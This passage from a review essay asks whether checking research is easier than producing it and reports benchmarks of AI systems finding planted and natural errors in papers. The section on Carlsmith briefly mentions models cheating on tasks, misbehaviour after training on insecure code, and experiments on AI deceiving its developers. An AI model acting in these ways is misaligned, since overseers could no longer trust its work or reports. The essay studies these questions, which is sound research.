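Breaking the assessment into smaller questions that people can judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. Some of those questions will still be fuzzy, and existing methods for combining the answers don't handle answers that depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues suggest adapting engineering techniques for mapping how pieces of evidence are connected.

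They offer no experiment of their own showing that reviewers miss the errors they describe. They propose one in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Researchers can also choose tasks where success is easier to measure. Anthropic researchers studying automated alignment chose to work on fixing failures such as deception, partly because public tests already exist for many of them. Wentworth thinks people generally choose such tasks, and that this is one reason checking seems easier than it is.

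## The view that it depends on the claim

If people tend to choose tasks they can check, those tasks must have features that make them checkable. Some researchers therefore doubt that checking is in general easier or harder than producing. They think it depends on the claim, and have tried to work out which features of a claim matter.

### Wei's conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that checking a task can take less work than doing it, about the same, or more. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly tell whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose and years to test.

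The diet example compares thinking of a claim with completing a trial to test it. A researcher who wanted to publish the claim would have to run the trial too, so producing the claim would also take years. But a reader who doubted the trial might have no easier way to settle the matter than running another one.

Wei also mentions BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but quick to check. According to *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the language model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one, and checking saved more work as the questions got harder. The same paper offers a counterpoint to the Instagram example. A program may be fairly easy to write, but showing that it has no security holes can take a full audit or a formal proof. Two claims about the same website can therefore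 differ greatly in how hard they are to check, since a visitor can confirm that it works but not that it is secure.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check in the way that AI training requires. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar list, saying that an AI system must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score.

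One of Wei's examples comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score best. The task is to fit 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A program can quickly check whether the 11 fit and whether the outer hexagon is smaller than the previous best. Even here, the easy check can show only that an arrangement is the best so far, not that it is the best possible.

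Most research papers lack several of Wei's properties. Referees take hours over each one and, as at NeurIPS, often disagree.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and AI systems have solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without most of the properties that make a task easy to check would struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with.

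*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares tasks more directly, using 37 language models and nine benchmarks. It calculates how much accuracy would improve if a model kept answering until a checker accepted an answer. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time and 60% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were consistently larger on some of the mathematical and logical tasks than on the other tasks, which included factual recall and general knowledge. This is good evidence that the task matters, but weaker evidence about research, because all nine benchmarks have answers that a program can score.

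### Carlsmith's division

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. They evaluate "number go up" research by whether a measurement improved, such as how well a language model predicts text. They evaluate "normal science", in which he includes mathematics, by whether an experiment was well run, a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. They evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, mostly by thinking and arguing about it.

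Alignment research includes all of these. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats on its tasks. They can train a model to write insecure code, find that it also misbehaves in other ways, and repeat the experiment with variations. But when they propose an overall safety strategy, or describe a danger that nobody can test for yet, others can only argue about it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate the measurements and experiments, but worries most about the conceptual work.

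He gives two reasons. Experiments let scientists test an idea repeatedly against new data, and formal methods let them check an argument without an experiment. Fields that have these tools have made clear progress that most experts agree on, while philosophers and futurists still disagree widely. He thinks even sciences are weaker where these tools are weaker. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, for example, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Experts can agree and be wrong, as they were about the aether, but philosophers seldom have experiments that could correct them.

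Carlsmith categorizes research by the tools for checking it, not by how much insight it took to produce. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so he does not count it as conceptual research. Work can also change category. Some questions about whether AI systems would deceive their developers were once purely theoretical, but researchers can now run experiments on them.

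In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter objects that normal science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would produce the same two figures. The commenter thinks one figure rests on a wrong assumption about what the experiment measured, because a chemical may leave the gap between two cells before the cells reabsorb it.

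Carlsmith replies that once somebody suggests this explanation, scientists can probably test it. The commenter answers that an AI system won't always suggest it. A person can usually verify the system's report that a paper is missing something, but if the system reports that the paper looks good, the person can't verify that nothing is missing. Experiments therefore help people confirm conceptual errors more than find them.

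### What the producer hands over

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing, for example, an answer key or thorough tests. In research, the producer is usually best placed to do this.

Suppose a researcher claims that a new program for loading parcels into vans never uses more than twice as many vans as necessary. If the researcher supplies only this claim, a checker can do little except try to invent such a program.

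Now suppose the researcher adds the weight of every parcel on one day and the van it went into. The parcels weigh 4,130 kg in total, so the company needed at least nine vans, and the program used eleven. The checker can confirm this in a spreadsheet within minutes, but only for that day, and the claim is about every possible day.

If the researcher also shares the code, the checker can try difficult cases, such as a day when all the small parcels arrive first. One failure would refute the claim, though no number of successes would prove it. The researcher's own tests would save the checker from thinking up cases if they included the difficult ones, but a researcher who wanted to fool the checker could leave those out. Carlsmith gives a similar example, in which a manager's review of an employee's code catches innocent mistakes but not bugs that the employee is trying to hide. The review is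 good enough only if the manager has other reasons to trust the employee.

If the researcher gives a step-by-step derivation, a reader can check the claim for every possible day without running anything, provided that the code really does put each parcel into the first van that has room for it. Under that rule, at most one van can end up half full or less, because if two did, every parcel in the later one would have fitted into the earlier one. So if the program uses k vans, the parcels weigh more than (k − 1)/2 full loads. Any other method therefore needs more than (k − 1)/2 vans too, so k is at most twice the minimum.

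If the researcher also writes the derivation as a formal proof, a program can check every step, so the reader no longer has to follow the argument. The reader still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the claim.

All of these checks could succeed and the program could still be useless, because the vans might run out of space before they reach 500 kg. The data, code, tests and proofs deal only with weight. The checker would have to think to ask how big the parcels are.

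Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes a related distinction between two kinds of uncertainty about what a language model should output. Some uncertainty disappears when the model gets more context, such as a clearer specification for a program or more tests for a medical diagnosis, but uncertainty about matters with no fixed answer, such as a reader's taste, remains. The size of the parcels has a fixed answer, so by analogy more information would solve the problem, but nobody knows to ask for it.

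### Whether "it depends" predicts anything

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion complains that Carlsmith claims only that some alignment progress is easy to verify and some is hard, "which seems uncontroversial". Any conditional view is open to this complaint. If its defenders call a claim easy to check whenever somebody has checked it successfully, no result can count against them. Carlsmith answers that it is important to know what makes work easier or harder to verify, and that experiments and formal methods are among the most important factors. Naming such factors makes the view testable, as long as people use them to classify claims before they see whether the checks succeed.

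Christiano, Wentworth and Carlsmith mostly argue about research in general, so it takes some interpretation to say what their arguments imply for particular errors. A reasonable reading is:

| Error | Checking is generally easier | Checking is not easier in general | It depends on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Checkers find most errors with little work. | Checkers find most errors, but few of them decide whether the paper is right. | Checkers find errors if the paper gives all the numbers, and miss them if it gives only the result. |
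| Statistical | Trained readers find most errors. | Readers catch a wrong p-value but miss a bad choice of analysis. | Checkers do well on whatever they can recompute, and need the data for the rest. |
| Code | Finding a bug takes much less work than writing the program. | Bugs that give plausible results survive review. | Checkers do badly with the paper alone, and much better when they can run the code. |
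| Proof | Experts find a false step much faster than they could prove the theorem. | Convincing false steps survive expert readers, as Kempe's did. | Readers miss more errors in long, difficult proofs, but a program rejects every invalid step in a formal one. |
| Conceptual | Checkers find fewer errors, but still more easily than they could design a sound study. | Checkers miss most errors because they don't know what to ask. | Data and code help little, and checkers do better where an experiment could expose the error. |

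The table makes the camps look further apart than they are, since Christiano and Wentworth both allow for exceptions.

The conditional view differs most from the others in its predictions about giving checkers more material. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in the same papers, then giving some checkers only the paper and others the data and code as well. The conditional view predicts that the extra files will greatly improve recall for code errors and for many statistical ones, but hardly at all for conceptual errors. If checkers did almost as well with the paper alone, that would support the view that checking is generally easier. If the files barely helped with any type of error, that would support Wentworth's view that the main difficulty is knowing what to look for.

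### Questions that divide the views

The predictions differ partly because people disagree about how often the checker has the evidence they need. By sending the work back, as Christiano suggests, the checker could get the van company's data and code, but not the size of the parcels unless they think to ask for it.

It also matters whether a machine can run the check, because otherwise the result depends on the checker's skill and attention, and the checker may approve work that is wrong. Motwani and colleagues note that selecting work by a checker's judgement raises its expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any of it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks, which have to be checked by this kind of judgement.

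People also disagree about whether checkers stay accurate as the work gets harder. GLM-4.5's results don't settle this because they measure effort, and a checker can save more work on harder questions while being wrong about them more often. Unlike many research questions, BrowseComp questions also state the conditions an answer has to meet. Interactive proofs and debate, in which a weaker checker questions stronger producers, are meant to keep checking accurate when the checker couldn't have done the work.

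Even accurate checkers can fall behind if producers generate more work than they have time to check. At Leike's estimate of 12 hours of refereeing per paper, reviewing 700 manuscripts would take 8,400 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. The software researcher Martin Monperrus advises "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and concludes that automated papers need automated verification. Keeping up with formal proofs mostly means buying more computing time, but keeping up with conceptual errors means either finding more experts or trusting an AI system to judge whether a study measures the right thing.

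## What AI checkers catch in whole papers

Researchers first planted errors in papers to test human referees. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, had accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names from referees or asking referees to sign their reports made no significant difference.

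For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* referees three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The referees found an average of 2.6 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference.

A typical referee therefore found between a quarter and a third of the major errors. Referees could probably find more if they tried, because these ones were reviewing as usual and had not been told to look for errors. Someone who has already found two good reasons to reject a paper may not bother to list a third. Still, these were experienced referees reading papers in their own field, and each missed most of the errors.

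### Models in 2025

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested AI checkers on natural errors. They started from preprints that their authors had withdrawn and papers criticised on PubPeer, where readers comment on published research. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had admitted it and a reader could see it in the paper. This left 91 errors in 83 papers, a test set called SPOT. Of these errors, 32 had led to a retraction and 59 to a correction.

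The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with a recall of 10.1%. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once, but models seldom found the same error repeatedly. In those four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

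The precision figure looks worse than it should, because most of the papers have only one recorded error and any other report counts as a false alarm. Recall and precision together imply that o3 made about 315 reports, nearly four per paper, so its precision could not have exceeded 29% even if every report had been correct. Son and colleagues examined some of the reports with experts and concluded that real but unrecorded errors were highly unlikely. That is hard to reconcile with the 263 errors that Bianchi and colleagues later confirmed in 60 published AI papers, although many of those were slips that no author would issue a correction for.

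In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors on a larger scale. They had two language models rewrite passages in papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, so that each change invalidated one of the paper's main claims. Filtering out trivial changes left 713 errors. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage among its first three 19.2% of the time and among its first ten 39.1% of the time.

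SPOT and FLAWS are good evidence about the models of 2025, but newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

### Errors planted in 2026

Paul Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. The models found nearly all the errors in his first batch, so he made the next ones harder, largely by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure. In the final version, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors at $0.30 a paper. Two commercial tools found fewer: Refine.ink found 57 at about $50 a paper, and Reviewer3 found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Another language model matched the reports to the planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked the matches.

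Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and mathematics. They ran the most expensive models on only 24 of them, three from each field. The best result came from GPT-5.5 working inside OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. With this program, GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when it read the whole paper at once. OpenAIReview comes from a University of Chicago laboratory, not OpenAI, and most of the people who ran the test work at the same university.

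OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85% of the errors in experimental design and analysis, 83% of the false claims and 70% of the faulty arguments, but only 47% of the small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign. This is surprising, because one would expect a sign error to be the easiest of these to check. A possible explanation is that a false claim usually conflicts with something nearby in the text, while a reader may have to rederive a formula to notice a flipped sign. Nguyen and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning, which may have made this harder. Some of the planted changes may not have been errors. The researchers examined 40 of them by hand and judged 33 to be valid errors. The doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and empirical claims.

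The most detailed of the 2026 tests is by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended. The errors were of four types:

- Citations: the paper misreports what a cited paper found, for example by turning an upper limit into a lower one.
- Numbers: figures conflict, as when the abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies and the paper analyses 14.
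- Mathematics: a formula is wrong, for example because a term is missing.
- General: this covers everything from typos to an abstract that contradicts the results.

Each altered copy of a paper contained one error of each type, at one of three levels of severity: subtle, clear or blatant. The researchers tested twelve systems, and the table shows the share of planted errors found by the three strongest, all given the same detailed instructions. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies with programs that check sums and formulas. GPT-5.5 read each paper in a single pass. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the model Claude Opus 4.7 and could write and run programs.

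| Papers | System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| Astrophysics | GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Astrophysics | Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Machine learning | Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
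| Machine learning | Claude Code | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% | 73% |

With 15 papers per field, most of the individual figures could be off by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between systems mean little. But the gap between citations and the other types in astrophysics is too large to be chance.

The strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Blatant errors were easier to find than subtle ones overall, but detection of general errors did not rise steadily with how obvious they were. In machine-learning papers, the nine capable systems found, on average, 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. Zubeldia and colleagues explain that their subtle general errors include typos, which are easy to spot. The checkers missed more than half of the clear errors, which include methods that conflict with the results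 and references to evidence that the paper never presents. Such errors matter much more than typos to a reader deciding whether to believe a paper.

### What the checker has to work with

How many errors a model finds depends heavily on its instructions. Claude Code found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when told only to write a referee report, and 61% when given detailed instructions on what to check. The model and its tools were the same both times. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs to test the papers' numbers and formulas. With the short request, it wrote none.

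The results are also relevant to the conditional view, which predicts that checkers with more resources do better on some types of error. In astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the number errors and 55% of the mathematical errors when it could only read the paper, and 91% and 71% when it could also run programs in Claude Code. It didn't do significantly better on citations or general errors, which a program can't easily test. In the machine-learning papers, which contain fewer formulas, the tools made no significant difference for any type of error.

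Access to the cited papers can help a checker find citation errors. Skepthical downloads the papers that a preprint cites and checks the claims against them. Claude Code could have done this too but never did, and the single-pass models had only what they had learned in training. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning it had no advantage, probably because the models had learned more of that literature in training. This fits the conditional view, since the extra information helped only where the models lacked it. But Skepthical also uses more models and makes more calls to them, which could explain some of its advantage.

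Skepthical takes about 24 minutes and $2.41 to check a typical astrophysics preprint. Leike estimates that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, which would make checking about 2,500 times faster. The comparison is unfair, though, because it sets an AI checker against human authors, and an AI would also produce papers quickly.

### Combining checkers

Combining several checkers finds more errors than using one, but fewer than if they missed errors independently, because some errors are hard for every current model. Six models running inside OpenAIReview individually found between 33% and 72% of the errors. Together they found 83.3%, but they would have found more than 99% if their misses had been independent. Litvak's eleven systems together missed seven errors, but would have missed almost none if their misses had been independent.

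Running the same model again seems to help less reliably than using a different one. Son and colleagues found that o3's recall rose from about 18% with one attempt to 38% with four. But when Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, the extra runs found no additional errors, though he did not vary the settings that control how much a model's answers differ from run to run.

Zubeldia and colleagues also found that, within a paper, catching one error hardly affected a checker's chance of catching another. The earlier estimate that a checker with 70% recall would usually miss at least one of four errors relies on this. No human referees looked for the planted errors in the three 2026 experiments, so nobody knows how many they would have found. A model that finds 70% of planted errors in a physics preprint has not necessarily done better than the *BMJ*'s referees, who faced different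 errors and a different task.

### How many reports are wrong

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on his ten papers and caught 71 of the planted errors. The other comments may be false alarms or real flaws that were already in the papers. At 20 minutes a comment, a person would need about 17 hours per paper to check every comment. In his test, the systems that found more errors also tended to make more comments.

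Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by also running every system on the unaltered papers. Their false-alarm rate is the share of a checker's reports on these papers that judges considered clearly false, whereas the rate in the earlier example was a share of the correct claims. Reports that the judges could not settle count towards the total but not as false, so precision can be below 95% even when the false-alarm rate is 5%.

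Most systems did well on this measure. Skepthical's rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, and it made about seven definite reports per paper. GPT-5.5 with the detailed instructions had rates of 3.4% and 13.0%, and Claude Code had rates of 3.5% and 6.8%.

Mathematics was the exception. Judges rejected 30% of the strong systems' mathematical reports in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their reports about general issues. Mathematical reports made up half of all false alarms. A report about a formula in a machine-learning paper is therefore probably wrong, even though the same systems found most of the planted mathematical errors.

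That conclusion depends on the judges, which are the least secure part of the experiment. The three AI judges agreed closely on whether a checker had found a planted error, when they had a record of the error to compare with. They agreed much less on whether a general report was false, when they had no such record. Skepthical's own mathematics program decided whether the mathematical reports were right. It had located only 7 of the 31 planted mathematical errors that Skepthical's reviews found in the astrophysics papers, and language models reading the whole paper found the rest. So some of the 67% may be correct reports that the program wrongly rejected. One of the researchers checked 132 of the decisions about planted errors by hand, all for a single paper, and agreed with 127, but nobody checked the decisions about false alarms.

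A checker that finds more errors can also raise more false alarms. When the researchers replaced the detailed instructions with a short list of the four kinds of error to look for, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the errors in astrophysics, up from 61%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 3.4% to 17.1%. Most of the extra false alarms concerned mathematics.

Users of AI checkers complain most about false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, where people used it on 1,100 papers and voted down 283 of its comments. The researchers had a language model sort those comments, and it classed 39% as false alarms, 17% as trivial, and 22% as correct points that the author had dismissed. Users voted up 407 comments and did not vote on the vast majority, so the votes are weak evidence of the tool's overall precision.

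### Papers as their authors wrote them

Bianchi and colleagues' checker found an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers. Slightly more than half involved mathematics or formulas. The average in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't explain the increase, because it remained when the checker read only the first ten pages.

People confirmed 83.2% of the reports they examined and judged how serious the mistakes were. They thought 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes could affect a paper's results or mislead a reader. The checker had marked 76 as serious, and 62 of these were among the 86, so it did nearly as well at picking out serious mistakes as at finding real ones. A reader short of time could look only at the reports marked serious. The proportion of serious mistakes would be lower in an ordinary sample, because the checker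 had marked at least one mistake as serious in each of these papers.

Other models flag errors much less reliably. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three freely downloadable models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their research methods, and told them not to mention errors they were unsure about. They reported clear errors in most of the articles in every journal, with the lowest share, 58%, in a humanities journal. Google's Gemma 3 reported errors in at least 97% of the articles in each journal. The share depended much more on the model than on the journal. Thelwall looked at claims about 30 of the articles and found that some were wrong and others were right but minor, such as a missing decimal point. Only two seemed plausible as serious problems, and those were too complex for him to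 be sure.

Both checkers flagged nearly every paper, but people confirmed most of the errors that Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported, while hardly any of those from Thelwall's were important. The two studies used different models and asked different questions. Bianchi and colleagues asked for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong sum, and had a second model discard doubtful reports. Thelwall asked about research methods, where whether something is an error is often debatable, and his models answered in one step.

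If a checker finds errors in 99% of papers, finding one in a particular paper does almost nothing to distinguish it from the rest. The number of errors reported is more informative. Nguyen and colleagues compared well-received papers with badly received ones, judging by citations, awards and referees' scores. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 22 comments on the badly received papers and 16 on the well-received ones. In 83% of pairs, the badly received paper got more comments. The researchers chose papers from the two extremes, so this figure would be lower for a typical pair.

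They also compared where AI systems and human reviewers reported problems in 70 papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICLR, another AI conference. On average, both commented on 7 paragraphs per paper, only the human reviewers on another 9, and only the AI systems on another 15. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty or scope. This suggests that AI checkers add to human reviewers rather than replace them, but not that they find errors people miss, because nobody checked whether the comments were right.

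### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Bianchi and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many objective mistakes a published AI paper contains. If 83.2% of the 4.66 mistakes the checker reports per paper are real, and it finds 60% of all mistakes, the average paper contains 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6, or about 6.5. But the 60% was measured on planted errors. If the checker finds only 30% of natural ones, the estimate doubles to about 13.

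Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, because whoever plants an error usually changes one passage of a finished paper and leaves the rest alone. When Zubeldia and colleagues changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in an abstract, the body of the paper still gave 14, and the table still had 14 rows. A natural error often doesn't contradict the rest of the paper. Reinhart and Rogoff's text, for example, agreed with their faulty spreadsheet.

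A language model wrote most of the planted errors in these tests. Nguyen and colleagues warn that language models may be good at noticing such errors, in which case the results overstate how well checkers would find mistakes that matter to human experts. Natural errors in published papers are also ones that the authors, and usually the referees, missed, so they are less likely to be easy to find.

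Other considerations point the opposite way. Experimenters can make planted errors as hard to find as they like. Litvak's systems found at most 71%, partly because he discarded an easier version of the test in which they found almost everything. Test sets of natural errors are not representative either. SPOT contains only errors that somebody noticed, that the paper's authors admitted, and that a reader can see without outside data. Nobody knows what unnoticed errors look like.

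The published results don't show which effect is larger, because the tests used different models, papers and scoring. o3 found 21% of the natural errors in SPOT. GPT-5 found 39% of the planted errors in FLAWS when allowed ten guesses, and 60% of those planted by Bianchi and colleagues. The gap between the two sets of planted errors is about as large as the gap between SPOT and FLAWS, so how experimenters choose and score errors matters at least as much as whether the errors are planted. A better test would run one checker on natural errors and on planted errors of the same types in the same papers.

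Even if individual planted errors were realistic, the proportions of each type might not be. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, a quarter of the errors were in citations. GPT-5.5 found 61% of all the errors, but it would have found only about 35% if 70% had been in citations and 10% in each of the other types. Litvak spread his errors evenly over the categories on his list.

He suggests estimating the real mix of errors in the literature from the checkers' own results. If checkers find 10% of planted errors of one type, then for every natural error of that type they report, there are probably ten in the literature. This assumes that checkers find natural and planted errors of that type at the same rate. It also fails for errors that no checker finds, because there are no reports to multiply.

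## Arithmetic and statistical errors

Anyone who doubts a sum in a paper can redo it, as long as the paper gives the numbers that went into it. Arithmetic, and the part of statistics that follows fixed formulas, therefore offer the best support for the view that checking research is easier than producing it. Collecting the data may have taken years, but checking a calculation requires only a few figures from the text and an accepted rule. AI checkers also do well on these errors. The strongest systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' test found between 80% and 91% of the planted errors in numbers.

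### A missing zero

In late 2024, news outlets around the world warned that black plastic kitchen utensils contained worrying levels of flame retardants linked to cancer. The warnings were based on a paper in the journal *Chemosphere* by researchers at Toxic-Free Future, an American nonprofit, and their colleagues. They estimated that people could take in 34,700 nanograms of one flame retardant a day from such utensils, and compared this with the daily dose unlikely to do any harm, 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. They calculated that dose as 42,000 nanograms for a 60 kg adult, which made the estimated intake 83% of the safe dose.

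But 7,000 × 60 is 420,000, as a commentator at McGill University pointed out, so the estimated intake was only 8% of the safe dose. Finding the error took one multiplication of two numbers from the paper, but the authors, the journal's referees and many reporters had missed it. A paper can contain hundreds of calculations, and few readers redo the ones that look reasonable. The 34,700-nanogram figure would have been much harder to check, because it depends on how much of the chemical the plastic contains and how much of it gets into food.

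The researchers stood by their conclusions. One of them told Scientific American, for *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*, that the comparison was meant as context and wasn't a key finding. Their main point was that these products shouldn't contain any of the chemicals.

Researchers soon showed that an AI model could have spotted the error in seconds, according to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025). But catching one known error doesn't show how often a model would wrongly flag errors in other papers. Steve Newman, a software developer, started the Black Spatula Project, whose volunteers test how many errors language models can detect in papers, how serious those errors are, and which models and instructions work best.

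By spring 2025 the project had checked around 500 papers. Newman told FQxI in *The AI Paper Proofers* that the work had become far more complicated than he had imagined, and that some of the questions were "almost philosophical in nature". Other researchers worried that such tools would damage reputations by reporting errors that weren't there. In August 2026, Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* described AI agents finding faults in decades-old papers.

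### Numbers that cannot be right

Some checks don't even require the underlying data. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people rated something in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that the average was 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, and 28 × 5.19 is 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so the reported average must be wrong.

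Nick Brown and James Heathers published this check in 2017 as the GRIM test. It works best on small samples. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 pairs of decimals can occur, so the test would catch a random typing error in the decimals 72% of the time. With 80 people it would catch 20%, and with 100 or more it would catch none, because every pair of decimals is then possible.

The test shows that something is wrong but not what. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the other 27 answers could add up to 140, and 140/27 rounds to 5.19. The average would then be right, and the error would be leaving out the missing answer. The average could also be right if each person's score is the average of three ratings, because 436/84 rounds to 5.19 too. Somebody has to read the paper, or write to its authors, to find out which explanation is true.

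Statcheck, a program developed by psychologists, does a similar check on p-values. Psychology papers usually report a test in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 1.90, p = .03". Here 1.90 measures the size of a difference relative to the noise in the data, and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of participants. These two numbers determine p, so Statcheck searches a paper for passages in this format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one.

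In this example the usual calculation gives p = 0.07, so the paper reports a nonsignificant result as significant. But if the authors had predicted the direction of the difference and tested only for that, p would be 0.034, which rounds to the reported .03. Whether this is an error depends on what they wrote about the test, and perhaps on whether they chose it before seeing the data.

According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), researchers ran statcheck on about 250,000 p-values and found at least one inconsistent p-value in around half the papers. Most of these inconsistencies didn't affect the conclusion, but in about one paper in eight, an inconsistency may have changed whether a result counted as significant. When statcheck's developers compared it with manual checks, it classified between 96.2% and 99.9% of the results correctly, depending on its settings and the developers' assumptions.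 It can't check results that authors omit or report in a format it can't read.

These papers had been published, so their authors and referees had already had a chance to find the errors. Statcheck found them because a program checks the two-hundred-thousandth p-value as reliably as the first. Checking by hand would also have been easier than running the experiments, but hardly anyone was doing it.

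### Doing a calculation and checking one

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) compares the skill of producing with the skill of checking, which neither tool does. It gave 12 language models calculations to do from medical physics, such as how much radiation a machine must deliver to give a patient the prescribed dose. For several types of calculation, the models also checked a colleague's work on the same inputs, sometimes from a worksheet showing every step and sometimes from only the final result. Half of the colleague's calculations contained a planted error. The models could not run programs, and a program graded their answers.

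The table shows seven of the models. The false-alarm columns give the share of correct calculations that a model rejected.

| Model | Own calculations right | Errors found, worksheet | False alarms, worksheet | Errors found, result only | False alarms, result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
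| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 69% | 61% | 95% | 71% |

The best models did the calculations and checked the worksheets almost perfectly, so their scores don't show which task is easier. Among the weaker models, some were better at checking and others at calculating. The small model gpt-oss-20b got 76.5% of its own calculations right and judged about 88% of the worksheets correctly. Mistral Large 3 did better than gpt-oss-20b on its own calculations but rejected two thirds of the correct worksheets. The scores aren't fully comparable, because a model can get half of the verdicts right by guessing and the checks covered only five of the ten types of calculation.

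The worksheet made a clear difference to several of the weaker models. To check a result without it, a model has to redo the calculation, so its own mistakes cause false alarms. Without the worksheet, gpt-oss-20b's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 39%. It also found more errors, but largely because it rejected more results overall. Each time Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected a correct result, it proposed a wrong one, so a physicist who accepted the correction would have introduced an error.

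Nusrat also calculates that at most 9% of the seven weaker checkers' alarms on bare results would be real if only 1% of the results they checked were wrong, which is closer to clinical practice than half. The planted errors were also mostly large. More than half changed the result by over 20%, and a simple rule that rejected unusual-looking results without calculating anything caught 37%.

### A worksheet with a step missing

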